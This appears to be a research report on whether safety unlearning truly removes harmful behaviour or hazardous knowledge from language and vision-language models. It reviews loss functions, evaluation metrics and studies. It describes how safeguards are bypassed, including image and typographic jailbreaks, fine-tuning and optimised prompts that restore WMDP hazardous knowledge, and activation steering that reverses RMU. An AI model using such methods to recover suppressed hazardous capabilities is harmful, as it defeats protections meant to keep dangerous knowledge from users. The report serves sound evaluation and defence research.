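# Does safety unlearning give a false sense of security? Recovering unlearned behaviour through images, speech and other inputs

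## What is safety unlearning, and where does it act in a model that takes several kinds of input?

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge while keeping the rest. It was first used for privacy. European data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten, and a developer who has trained a model on someone's records needs a way to honour a deletion request without retraining the whole model. Researchers have since applied unlearning to safety, where the target might be a model's tendency to help with crimes, or specialist knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. They often do and check this work in text, but many current models also accept images or speech, and each kind of input (called a modality) enters the model by its own route.

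The developer supplies a forget set, the examples a model should stop answering, and usually a retain set, examples on which it should stay unchanged. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that have long shared the name "unlearning", each with its own standard of success. For a privacy request, the ideal result is the model that training would have produced without those particular records. This standard is too weak for safety, because even if a thousand harmful answers are removed from the training data, the remaining data may still teach the model to give similar ones. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore distinguish the forget set, $S$, from $S^{\text{full}}$, all the training examples that show the behaviour. They ask that the unlearned model be statistically indistinguishable from one trained on everything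 except $S^{\text{full}}$. They concede that listing $S^{\text{full}}$ may be impossible in practice, so a method has to generalise from the examples it gets. The definition does not limit $S^{\text{full}}$ to text, so a method given a text-only forget set relies entirely on generalisation to cover requests made through images and sound.

*Position* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that "unlearning" should refer only to deleting precisely specified data and that preventing unsafe answers is a matter of policy. Safety researchers have mostly kept the broader usage.

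Safety unlearning can target either harmful behaviour or hazardous knowledge. A model that has unlearned a harmful behaviour no longer complies with harmful requests, but it may still hold the facts it would need to do so. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) aimed for this result in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, and accepted blank or nonsensical output as long as it was harmless. A model that has unlearned knowledge cannot supply it even when it tries to answer. To measure this, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Unlearning succeeds on this benchmark when accuracy falls towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing while scores on other subjects hold up. A model could do well on a test of one kind of unlearning and badly on a test of the other.

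Refusal training, the more familiar safeguard, leaves the capability in place. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining, and it learns to infer from the request whether to help. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes safety training as teaching a model when to use a capability, and unlearning as aiming to remove the capability whatever the context. Li and colleagues give a practical argument for going further than refusals. Attackers can get past refusal training with adversarial prompts (a jailbreak), but a jailbroken model that lacks the knowledge still cannot provide it. *ConceptGuard* (2026) notes that it is contested whether unlearning delivers this advantage, because further training can largely undo one of the leading methods.

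### The three-term loss

The main studies of harmful behaviour across text and images share one recipe. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, adapted it from Yao and colleagues, and Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used it again with the same weights. Training adjusts the model to minimise

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(a^{-} \mid q) \;+\; \ell(a^{+} \mid q) \;+\; \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid b)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid b)\big)$$

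where $q$ is a harmful request, $a^{-}$ a harmful answer to it, $a^{+}$ a fixed refusal and $b$ a benign input. The cross-entropy $\ell$ is high when the model gives an answer low probability, and $p_0$ and $p$ are the output probabilities of the original model and the current one.

The part with the minus sign is gradient ascent on harmful answers. Ordinary training lowers an answer's cross-entropy, which makes the model more likely to produce it, and the minus sign reverses this. Yao and colleagues chose ascent because it needs only examples of what the model should not write, which are easier to collect than good answers, but it has no natural stopping point. When they applied it alone to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the loss on harmful answers had risen to about 60 after some 200 batches, yet the model still produced harmful text. By about 1,000 batches it had stopped, but it now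 answered harmless questions with nonsense as well as harmful ones.

The next term trains the model to refuse. In the original recipe, Yao and colleagues paired each harmful request with random, unrelated answers. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced these with a sentence such as "I cannot assist with this", to keep the output meaningful and because some evaluation tools rely on such phrases. This term is therefore refusal training, and it has twice the weight of the ascent term. Chakraborty and colleagues also use it without ascent, combined with ordinary training on benign questions, as the supervised fine-tuning baseline against which they compare unlearning. They suggest that ascent first weakens the model's tendency to give the harmful answer, which makes the refusal easier to learn without memorising particular prompts. This hypothesis leaves open how much of a given drop in harmful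 answers comes from forgetting and how much from learning to refuse.

The last term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were before unlearning. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on benign inputs, which measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original. Yao and colleagues found that this preserved normal performance better than plain training on benign answers. They also found that the forget and retain sets should have the same format. If one consists of questions and answers and the other of book text, the model can learn to decide what to write from the format of the prompt, without unlearning the concept. When unlearning uses text alone, both sets are text, so no term of the loss is computed on an image.

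Two other objectives recur in the literature, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses both as comparison methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a repair of gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and threw away the preferred half. What remains is

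$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\big(1 + \rho^{\beta}\big)$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\rho$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. As the current model's probability falls, this ratio approaches zero and so does the loss, which means that an example the model has already unlearned stops pushing on the weights. Setting $\beta$ close to zero brings plain gradient ascent back. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the slide towards a useless model is exponentially slower than under ascent.

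Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives, training pushes the activations for forget-set text at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector, while a penalty keeps those for retain-set text where they were:

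$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|M_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|M_\theta(x_r) - M_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $M$ stands for the activations at that layer, $x_f$ and $x_r$ for text from the forget and retain sets, $u$ for the random direction and $c$ for its size. The method comes from Li and colleagues. Their earlier version, CUT, steered along the difference between the activations for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" prompts. On Zephyr-7B, an open language model, CUT reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and lowered the score on a broad test of general knowledge by only 1.5 points. However, scores on introductory virology and computer security also fell sharply.

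### From a question to an answer

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, has three main parts. A vision encoder converts an image into numerical features, a connector converts these into a form the language backbone can use, and the backbone produces the answer. The backbone is a language model that developers have usually trained on text before attaching the other two parts.

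When someone types "Is foxglove poisonous?", the model splits the sentence into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, and the backbone generates an answer from these vectors, token by token. It doesn't use the encoder or the connector. If the person instead uploads a photograph of a foxglove and types "Is this plant poisonous?", the model uses all three components. In the notation of Chakraborty and colleagues, the encoder turns the image $x_I$ into features $e_I = \mathcal{V}(x_I)$, the connector maps these into the backbone's space as $e_{IT} = \mathcal{P}(e_I)$, and the backbone generates the answer $y_T = \mathcal{L}(e_T, e_{IT})$ from the typed words and the projected image. The typed question doesn't name the plant, so the backbone has to identify it from the image vectors. A typographic image, which is a picture containing the words of a request, also passes through the encoder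 and the connector, even though its content is text. Speech models typically follow the same design, with an audio encoder in front.

The same backbone processes every version of the question, so Chakraborty and colleagues expected that unlearning in text might also protect against image inputs. How closely the vectors from a picture resemble those from the equivalent words depends partly on the connector, which has three common designs.

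LLaVA-1.5 has the simplest connector, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is two layers of ordinary neural network that convert the encoder's features into vectors of the kind the backbone uses for tokens. These vectors sit in the input sequence alongside the typed words. InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, a small network with 32 learned query vectors. The queries draw information from the image features through cross-attention, an operation that lets one set of vectors collect content from another, and only the 32 resulting vectors go on to the backbone. IDEFICS keeps image features out of the word sequence and adds cross-attention layers throughout the backbone, which let the text draw on the image at many depths. A learned gate on each added layer controls how much image information enters.

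Balaji and colleagues compare these three models because all have backbones from the LLaMA family, which makes the connector the main architectural difference. The models also have different vision encoders, and IDEFICS has nine billion parameters while the others have seven billion, so the connector may not explain every difference in results.

Safety unlearning usually changes only the backbone. Chakraborty and colleagues freeze the encoder and the connector, and Balaji and colleagues do the same in their main experiments. Both groups train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the backbone, and leave its original weights fixed. Methods for other kinds of unlearning vary more in which parts of the model they change. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that update every parameter, only the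 vision encoder, or a selected subset of layers, and others that change no weights but intervene while the model is running. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) formulates unlearning as an update to the vision encoder and the parts that fuse image and text. Updating those parts makes sense when the aim is to break the link between a face and a name, but a harmful request can arrive without an image, in which case an edit to the vision encoder would have no effect.

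### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

Any claim about unlearning assumes a threat model, or description of what an attacker can do. Under query access, the attacker can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Balaji and colleagues assume only this access. In their scenario, a company offers the model through an online interface, and the attacker asks through the modality that the company did not unlearn. They place this attacker among the weakest in the field because the attack needs no optimisation or special tools. Li and colleagues also assume access through an interface, but their attacker sees the model's scores for possible next tokens as well as the text.

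An attacker with weight access holds the model itself, for example by downloading an open model, and can inspect its activations or train it further. Two of the three attacks that Lin and colleagues devised need this access. These attacks fine-tune the unlearned model on data similar to the forget set, or on different but related data, using the original model's answers as labels. The third needs only query access, because it adds suggestive context to the prompt. Some services let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, which falls between weight access and query access. Li and colleagues point out that the provider of such a service can run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

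For harmful behaviour, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a chosen judge counts as answered. With $N$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_N$ it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(r_i)$$

where $s(r_i)$ is 1 if the judge counts response $r_i$ as a success for the attacker and 0 otherwise. Everything hangs on $s$. Refusal-string matching searches the response for stock phrases, 28 of them in the version that Balaji and colleagues use, such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". If none appears, the attack has succeeded. The alternative is a safety classifier, usually a version of Llama Guard, a language model trained to label responses as safe or unsafe under a list of hazards.

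String matching and Llama Guard can disagree widely about the same responses. When Chakraborty and colleagues put harmful text questions to LLaVA-1.5 before any unlearning, the attack success rate was 48 per cent by string matching and 16 per cent by Llama Guard. String matching counts a blank or garbled reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The refusal term in the three-term loss also lowers the string-matching rate fairly directly, since it trains the model to produce the phrases that string matching searches for. A low rate on this measure is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears to be.

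Llama Guard errs in the opposite direction, by missing unsafe responses. Balaji and colleagues had three people label responses without knowing which model had produced them, and compared the majority verdict with both judges on 175 responses. Llama Guard caught 51 per cent of the responses that people called unsafe, and string matching caught 72 per cent. When Llama Guard did flag a response, it was right 90 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for string matching. Llama Guard missed 74 per cent of the unsafe responses from unlearned models. That figure rests on a small number of cases, but the pattern is plausible because unlearned models tend to comply partially and in ways that are easy to overlook. Twelve responses refused the request but still leaked part of the harmful information, which neither judge was built to detect.

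## What separates removing a behaviour from hiding it?

An attack success rate covers only the requests that testers tried. A model that answers none of them may have lost the knowledge needed to answer, which researchers call removal or deep unlearning. Or it may still have that knowledge but fail to use it on those inputs, which they call suppression or shallow unlearning. Both models get the same score, but an attacker who can try other inputs will have more success against the model that kept the knowledge.

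Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a strict definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Had the answer been 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the model's weights. Once a method has fully removed the fact, nothing in the weights should depend on which year is the true one:

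$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning method and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights contain no trace of the answer, no attack can extract it from them. A company that keeps its weights private could settle for a weaker standard, that the model responds to every attack its users could carry out as if it had never learned the material. A model that meets this standard might still be inadequate for a company that publishes its weights.

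### Tests of depth

Nobody can compute this mutual information for a large model, so researchers rely on substitutes.

| Test | Access it needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence on the forget set | Queries | The model may answer a request in other words |
| Silence under paraphrase and added context | Queries | Untried wordings, languages or formats may work |
| Silence in another modality | Queries | The model may simply read that modality badly |
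| Match with a model retrained without the data | A retrained model | The two may differ on inputs that nobody compared |
| Slow relearning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | The method may have made the model hard to train |
| Absence from internal activations | Weights | The readout may miss knowledge in a different form |

Direct questions about the forgotten data are the easiest test for an unlearned model to pass. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that models with zero accuracy on this data can still be fully restored from their internal representations. Rewording or translating the questions makes the test harder. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evaluations in which unlearning in one language failed to carry over to others, which is the closest parallel in text to a change of modality. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model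 can often work out a fact it no longer recalls by reasoning through several steps from related knowledge, which direct questions don't test. A model that has forgotten someone's employer might infer it from the office address and the colleagues' names.

Comparison with a retrained model comes closest to the definition of removal, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. Researchers therefore often work with artificial data. TOFU, a common benchmark, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A researcher can fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on all but a few, and use the second as the reference. However, Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from a short fine-tuning phase may be easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining, so TOFU results may overstate how well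 a method works.

Relearning tests retrain the model on the forgotten material and measure how quickly it comes back. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's excess error over the whole course of retraining:

$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^{\infty} \big[\Phi_t - \Phi^{*}\big]\,dt$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the error on the forget set after retraining for time $t$ and $\Phi^{*}$ is the error of a fully trained model. A large value means slow relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that this delay is at most the current excess loss multiplied by the condition number, which describes how awkward the loss surface is to descend. The condition number need not have anything to do with memory. A method can therefore score well by making the model hard to train, and Tran and Woo's own method adds noise to the weights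 partly to delay recovery.

Deeb and Roger object that a relearning time also means little without a comparison, because nobody knows how many steps a model that had never learned the material would need. *Lost but not erased* (2026) made such a comparison for speech by training models on German for 8,400 updates, switching them abruptly to French, and later timing their return to 70 per cent accuracy in German. These models got there faster than controls that had never been exposed to German, but lost the advantage when the researchers removed their earliest layers. For hazardous knowledge, the natural control is a model whose developers filtered the material out before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that such models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. A model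 can be even slower to learn a subject than these filtered models, since *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing the subject during pretraining, on top of filtering, made it substantially harder to teach afterwards than filtering alone.

Researchers with the weights can also look for the knowledge directly. The logit lens, a simple readout, takes the activations partway through a model and decodes them as if they came from the last layer. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a test that intervenes instead. They run the unlearned model on a question, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and record how far the original's log-probability for the right answer drops. They do the same with activations from a model trained without the data, which shows how large the drop should be if the knowledge is absent.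 With $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ for these two drops at layer $l$, the score for a question is

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

summed over the layers where the knowledge makes a measurable difference. Zero means intact and one means erased.

The two kinds of readout can give conflicting results. For one question, in a model trained to give replies such as "I don't know" in place of the forgotten answers, the erasure score was 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with the patching test. Unlearning had moved the activations into a form that the fixed decoder could not read but the later layers of the original model could. In another model trained this way, erasure scores averaged 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 for names,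 book titles and other details. This training resembles the refusal term in the three-term loss, which is some reason to expect safety unlearning to be shallow too. However, Lee and colleagues tested only recall of facts about invented authors. They suggest 0.77 as the threshold for calling a model erased. Among the best configurations of their eight methods, two passed it, and one of those did poorly on the study's other measures.

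### Recovering hazardous knowledge from text models

The best-known evidence of suppression concerns RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared it with NPO and with a model they had trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 64.4 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. All three safeguards cut this to between 28 and 30 per cent, close to guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain set, which is built not to overlap with the hazardous material. Accuracy rose to 61.6 per cent for RMU, compared with 57.0 per cent for the refusal training it was supposed to improve on and 52.7 per cent for NPO. The models lost hardly any general knowledge.

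Inspecting the same model's activations would not have revealed the knowledge it still held. When Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of the RMU model, the best result was 31.8 per cent. Deeb and Roger explain such cases by distinguishing what a model computes on a given input from what its weights contain. A readout of the activations can only find knowledge that the model has retrieved for that input.

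Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that on hazardous prompts RMU's random vector overwhelms the rest of the computation, so the model produces gibberish. When they stopped the model from writing to the vector's direction in its activations, it became coherent again and regained about 71 per cent of the lost accuracy in biology and 45 per cent in cybersecurity. Part of RMU's effect therefore goes deeper, and in cybersecurity that part is the larger one. RMU's developers were mainly concerned with attackers who reach the model only through its interface, and RMU does look better in tests restricted to prompts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight methods across three model families and found RMU robust, while a model treated with another method revealed much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge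 after a trivial change to the prompt.

More recently, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reverses the forgetting without further training or giving the model the beginning of the answer, conditions that recovery had seemed to need. It treats the shift in activations that unlearning produces as a direction of suppression, and steers the model along this direction while it runs.

### Did the test put the answer back?

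When a model recovers unlearned material after retraining, the retraining may have taught the material again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen on a standard benchmark. They turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on the questions about some of the fictional authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about the other authors, which it had never encountered. The questions apparently contain patterns that help a model guess, and a relearning test would have counted the improvement as recovered knowledge.

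Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9 per cent by placing an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of that length can hold about 1,500 bits, and that the answers to 55 per cent of the biology questions need only about 1,430. This doesn't show that the string held the answers, and it is hard to see how most of them could have got in, since Łucki and colleagues optimised it on just six questions. But Feng and colleagues also constructed a string that raised a model with no unlearning from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, so a string can improve scores without reversing any unlearning. They also found that the RMU model's accuracy fell from 53.9 to 26.3 per cent when it had to write out the answer instead of choosing a letter. Recovery on a multiple-choice test may therefore overstate what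 an attacker could use.

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule out re-teaching. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Their baseline was the original model after the same retraining, so any benefit from practising the question format should largely cancel out. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88 per cent of the baseline accuracy after every unlearning method they tried, provided the method had damaged the model's other knowledge by no more than 5 per cent. Since the retraining facts could not have supplied the test answers, the model must still have held them.

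Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reversed unlearning with small amounts of loosely related text, and a common explanation was that the text worked because its topic was close. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this explanation on TOFU by making a model forget ten authors and then trying to restore their full names. One retraining set contained questions about other facts about the forgotten authors and even included their names. The other contained questions that asked for full names in the same sentence pattern, but only those of different authors. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored nothing, while the second restored the forgotten names after a few updates. The second set didn't contain those names, so it can't have retaught them. Gradient ascent seems to have mostly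 blocked a form of question. If so, there is little reason to expect the block to hold when the question is presented as an image.

### Forgotten faces

Lin and colleagues extended these tests to a vision-language model. They picked ten public figures whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B already recognised, used 13 methods to make it forget three of them, and kept the other seven as the retain set. Each person had 500 pictures, a fifth of them for testing. For eight of the methods, the table shows the percentage of test pictures in which the model correctly named the person when asked who it was.

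| Method | Weights changed | Retained faces | Forgotten faces | Forgotten, with a cue | Forgotten, after retraining on 1% of the forget set | Forgotten, after 200 unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 81 | 77 | 90 | – | – |
| NPO | All | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNDIAL | All | 3 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 27 |
| WGA | All | 93 | 60 | 64 | 88 | 88 |
| RMU | All | 41 | 46 | 79 | 78 | 71 |
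| RAZOR | Vision encoder | 40 | 6 | 15 | 78 | 14 |
| HFRU | Vision encoder | 99 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| SLUG | One layer | 21 | 4 | 33 | 87 | 11 |
| MMUnlearner | Selected weights | 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the zeros come from broken models. Five of the 13 methods, including NPO and plain gradient ascent, stopped the model from naming almost all the target faces, but also left it able to name fewer than 5 per cent of the faces it was supposed to keep. After training on 600 unrelated pictures, the gradient ascent model named exactly one retained face in seven, the same score it would get by giving every picture the same name. When a model is this damaged, its failure to name the target faces doesn't show whether they were removed or hidden.

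Asking a yes-or-no question instead changed several results. The UNDIAL model almost never named a forgotten person, but when asked whether the picture showed that person, by name, it said yes for 64 per cent of the pictures. This suggests that some recognition survived, although the test always supplies the correct name, so a model that tends to say yes would also score well. HFRU, which edits the vision encoder, forgot the faces under both kinds of question and still recognised nearly all the other faces.

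In their context attack, Lin and colleagues put a vague description of the person before the question, for example that he is a veteran football coach. The RMU model then named 79 per cent of the forgotten faces, up from 46 per cent. They interpret such changes as evidence that the cue reactivates associations that unlearning left in place. But the cue also helped the original model, and it raised the RMU model's score on retained faces from 41 to 80 per cent, so it may have repaired a general difficulty with naming people. The cue also narrows the candidates, and a test with the cue but no picture would show how much of the gain came from guessing.

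Retraining on the forgotten faces had the largest effect. One per cent of the forget set, about a dozen pictures, took SLUG from 4 to 87 per cent. That is ten points above the original model, so retraining did more than lift a suppression. Since the original model had supplied the labels, the pictures may have taught the faces again, or made the model more likely to name a face. The experiment did not try the same pictures on a model that had never been trained on these people. Of the methods that left a usable model, HFRU and MMUnlearner were the most resistant, but their resistance was limited. HFRU went from 8 per cent after retraining on a tenth of the forget set to 97 per cent after a quarter, by which point MMUnlearner had reached 45 per cent.

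Training on unrelated pictures avoids the re-teaching problem, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it mainly damages retained knowledge and does not bring the identities back. This is right for most of the methods, but in their full results RMU, WGA and UNDIAL are partial exceptions at the smallest dose of 200 pictures. UNDIAL is the most informative, because the model's score on retained faces rose from 3 to 97 per cent as it began naming forgotten ones again. Pictures of other things can't teach a model who George Osborne is, so these three cases are better evidence of suppression than the much larger recoveries after retraining on his face. With more unrelated pictures, the scores on forgotten and retained faces both fell again.

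### What a change of input can show

Changing the input modality doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't re-teach a behaviour through training. It can also leave the content of the request unchanged, as when the question is shown as an image of its text, and such an image hasn't been optimised to produce particular answers. If a model refuses the typed question but answers the image, its weights already contained what it needed to answer. Several models do this with harmful requests. The attacker needs only query access, so the result counts against the developer even under the narrowest threat model, where recovery by fine-tuning might not.

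This argument holds only if the picture adds no information. A photograph of a labelled diagram could contain part of the answer, as Lin and colleagues' cues might, so a fair test would give the same picture to the original model and, ideally, to one that had never learned the material. The second control matters for harmful behaviour because a capable model might assemble a harmful answer from ordinary knowledge that nobody tried to remove. A picture's failure to bring the behaviour back does not prove that the behaviour is gone, since the model may have misread the picture. Feng and colleagues argue that a model has not unlearned information it still gives out in another format, so they recommend that evaluators report leakage across a whole grid of formats.

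Some unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from only one type of input. *MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) aims for a model that fails to recognise a target person in an image, but still perceives everything else in images and answers text questions about the person correctly. Its method estimates how much each weight matters for the target pictures and how much for everything the model should retain, then applies gradient ascent only to weights that matter more for the targets. On one benchmark of fictitious profiles, this lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on picture questions about the forgotten people from 55.2 to 44.0 per cent, while accuracy on text questions fell only from 55.0 to 54.4 per cent.

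Huo and colleagues count the text score as half of their achievement, which makes sense if the worry is that strangers could identify people from photographs. If a developer were trying to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon, the same two scores would mean that the unlearning had failed, because anyone could get the answer by typing the question.

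## Can unlearning in text alone protect a model against harmful images?

If a model can forget a face in pictures and still answer typed questions about the person, it might also forget a harmful answer in text and still give it when the request includes a picture. Chakraborty and colleagues made the main case for expecting text unlearning to protect against such requests too. This report has so far cited their study as *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, but its final title is *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024).

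The argument for unlearning in text alone rests on the model's architecture. The language backbone writes the answer whether a person sends words, pictures, sound or a mixture, so training it not to write harmful answers should protect the model against every kind of input. The alternative is to collect safety data for each kind of input. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that this can keep up, because each new modality needs its own dataset and an attacker can split a request between modalities in more ways than any dataset will cover.

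The shared backbone can't be the whole argument, though. Refusal training acts on the same backbone, and pictures had already got past it, which was the problem that prompted the study. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore need unlearning to generalise where refusal training did not. They locate the difference in what happens once a model has begun to comply. Refusal training teaches it to recognise harmful requests, but if a picture escapes recognition and the model writes the first few words of a harmful answer, its ordinary skill at continuing a text takes over. Gradient ascent also acts on the rest of the answer. The loss for a harmful answer $a$ of $n$ tokens is

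$$\ell(a \mid q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, q)$$

and raising it makes harmful tokens less likely to follow the harmful tokens before them. Those earlier tokens are text even when the request was a picture, so an unlearned model might turn back partway through. Chakraborty and colleagues show one reply that does this: it opens as if to explain how to make the objects in a picture, then ends the same sentence by declining. A single reply is thin evidence for a mechanism, but the idea does give a reason why unlearning might transfer better than refusal training.

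### The original experiment

Chakraborty and colleagues used the three-term loss to train LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-1.6, each with a backbone of seven billion parameters, without any images. The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful text requests with answers, and the retain set came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

They then attacked the models with two sets of pictures and text. Jailbreak in Pieces puts the harmful content in the picture, while the typed instruction refers only to the objects shown. MiniJailbreakV is a sample from JailbreakV, a collection of attacks from eight sources. For comparison, they also ran unlearning on FigStep, a small set of typographic images, with ordinary questions about photographs as the retain set. They gave two further models ordinary safety fine-tuning, one on FigStep and the other on JailbreakV. The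 table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 in per cent and training times in hours.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces, Llama Guard | MiniJailbreakV, Llama Guard | Jailbreak in Pieces, human raters | FigStep, human raters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | 92.0 | 53.8 | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 28.5 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
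| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 61.1 | 38.2 | 32.7 | 30.8 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning on JailbreakV | 7.9 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 14.3 |

Text unlearning cut the success rate on both attack sets by at least nine tenths. String matching gave similar rates, 8.0 and 5.1 per cent. It counts garbled replies as successful attacks, so the model must have been producing recognisable refusals most of the time. The success rate fell even more for LLaVA-1.6, from 54.9 to 2.1 per cent on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.7 to 1.6 per cent on miniJailbreakV.

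The FigStep results may be the most impressive. The text-unlearned model had never trained on typographic images, yet human raters found it about as safe on FigStep as the model trained on FigStep's own images. Balaji and colleagues later got rates below 5 per cent on FigStep with all three connector designs, but a more varied set of typographic images brought back much of the harmful behaviour.

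Text unlearning also took only about two hours on a single graphics card, while every run with images took more than six times as long. Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5 answered short questions about photographs as accurately as before (68.5 per cent, against 68.2). Its longer answers about pictures lost some quality, and their average score from a model that predicts human preferences fell from −0.31 to −0.48.

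### Was it the text or the data?

Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that unlearning with images brought no benefit for the extra computation. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two unlearning runs differed in dataset as well as modality. The text run used PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers many kinds of harmful request, while the image run used FigStep, which is small and has a single visual style. The fine-tuning runs suggest that the choice of dataset could matter a lot. With the method and modality held fixed, moving from FigStep to the more varied JailbreakV reduced the success rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 61.1 to 7.9 per cent. That drop is more than twice the gap between text unlearning and image unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues did not run unlearning on JailbreakV, which would have been a fairer comparison with text unlearning.

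The image run was also at a disadvantage because FigStep contains harmful requests but no harmful answers. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used the original LLaVA-1.5's replies as the answers to forget. Human raters judged only 54 per cent of that model's FigStep replies harmful. If the training replies were similar, nearly half of the replies that gradient ascent trained the model to forget were harmless.

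The human ratings also narrow the gap between the two unlearning runs on Jailbreak in Pieces, from 21 points to 8. Each volunteer rated 252 responses across five models and three test sets, or about 17 per combination if they were spread evenly, so an 8-point gap could come down to one or two responses. The same caution applies to the fine-tuned JailbreakV model, which matched text unlearning according to Llama Guard but did worse in the human ratings. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker image run to poor data coverage and conclude that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including images. Their results support this conclusion better than they support ranking text above images.

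Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, removed much of the confound by unlearning the same examples in different forms. They made three versions of each example in VLGuard, a safety dataset that pairs pictures with questions. The paired version kept both, the text version replaced the picture with a one-sentence caption, and the image version kept the picture but dropped the specific question. They used NPO to unlearn 341 examples from LLaVA-1.5, one version at a time, and measured how often the model refused unsafe test questions or gave an irrelevant reply. The original model did so 28.7 per cent of the time. Unlearning raised this to 32.6 per cent with pairs, 35.5 per cent with images and 47.6 per cent with text.

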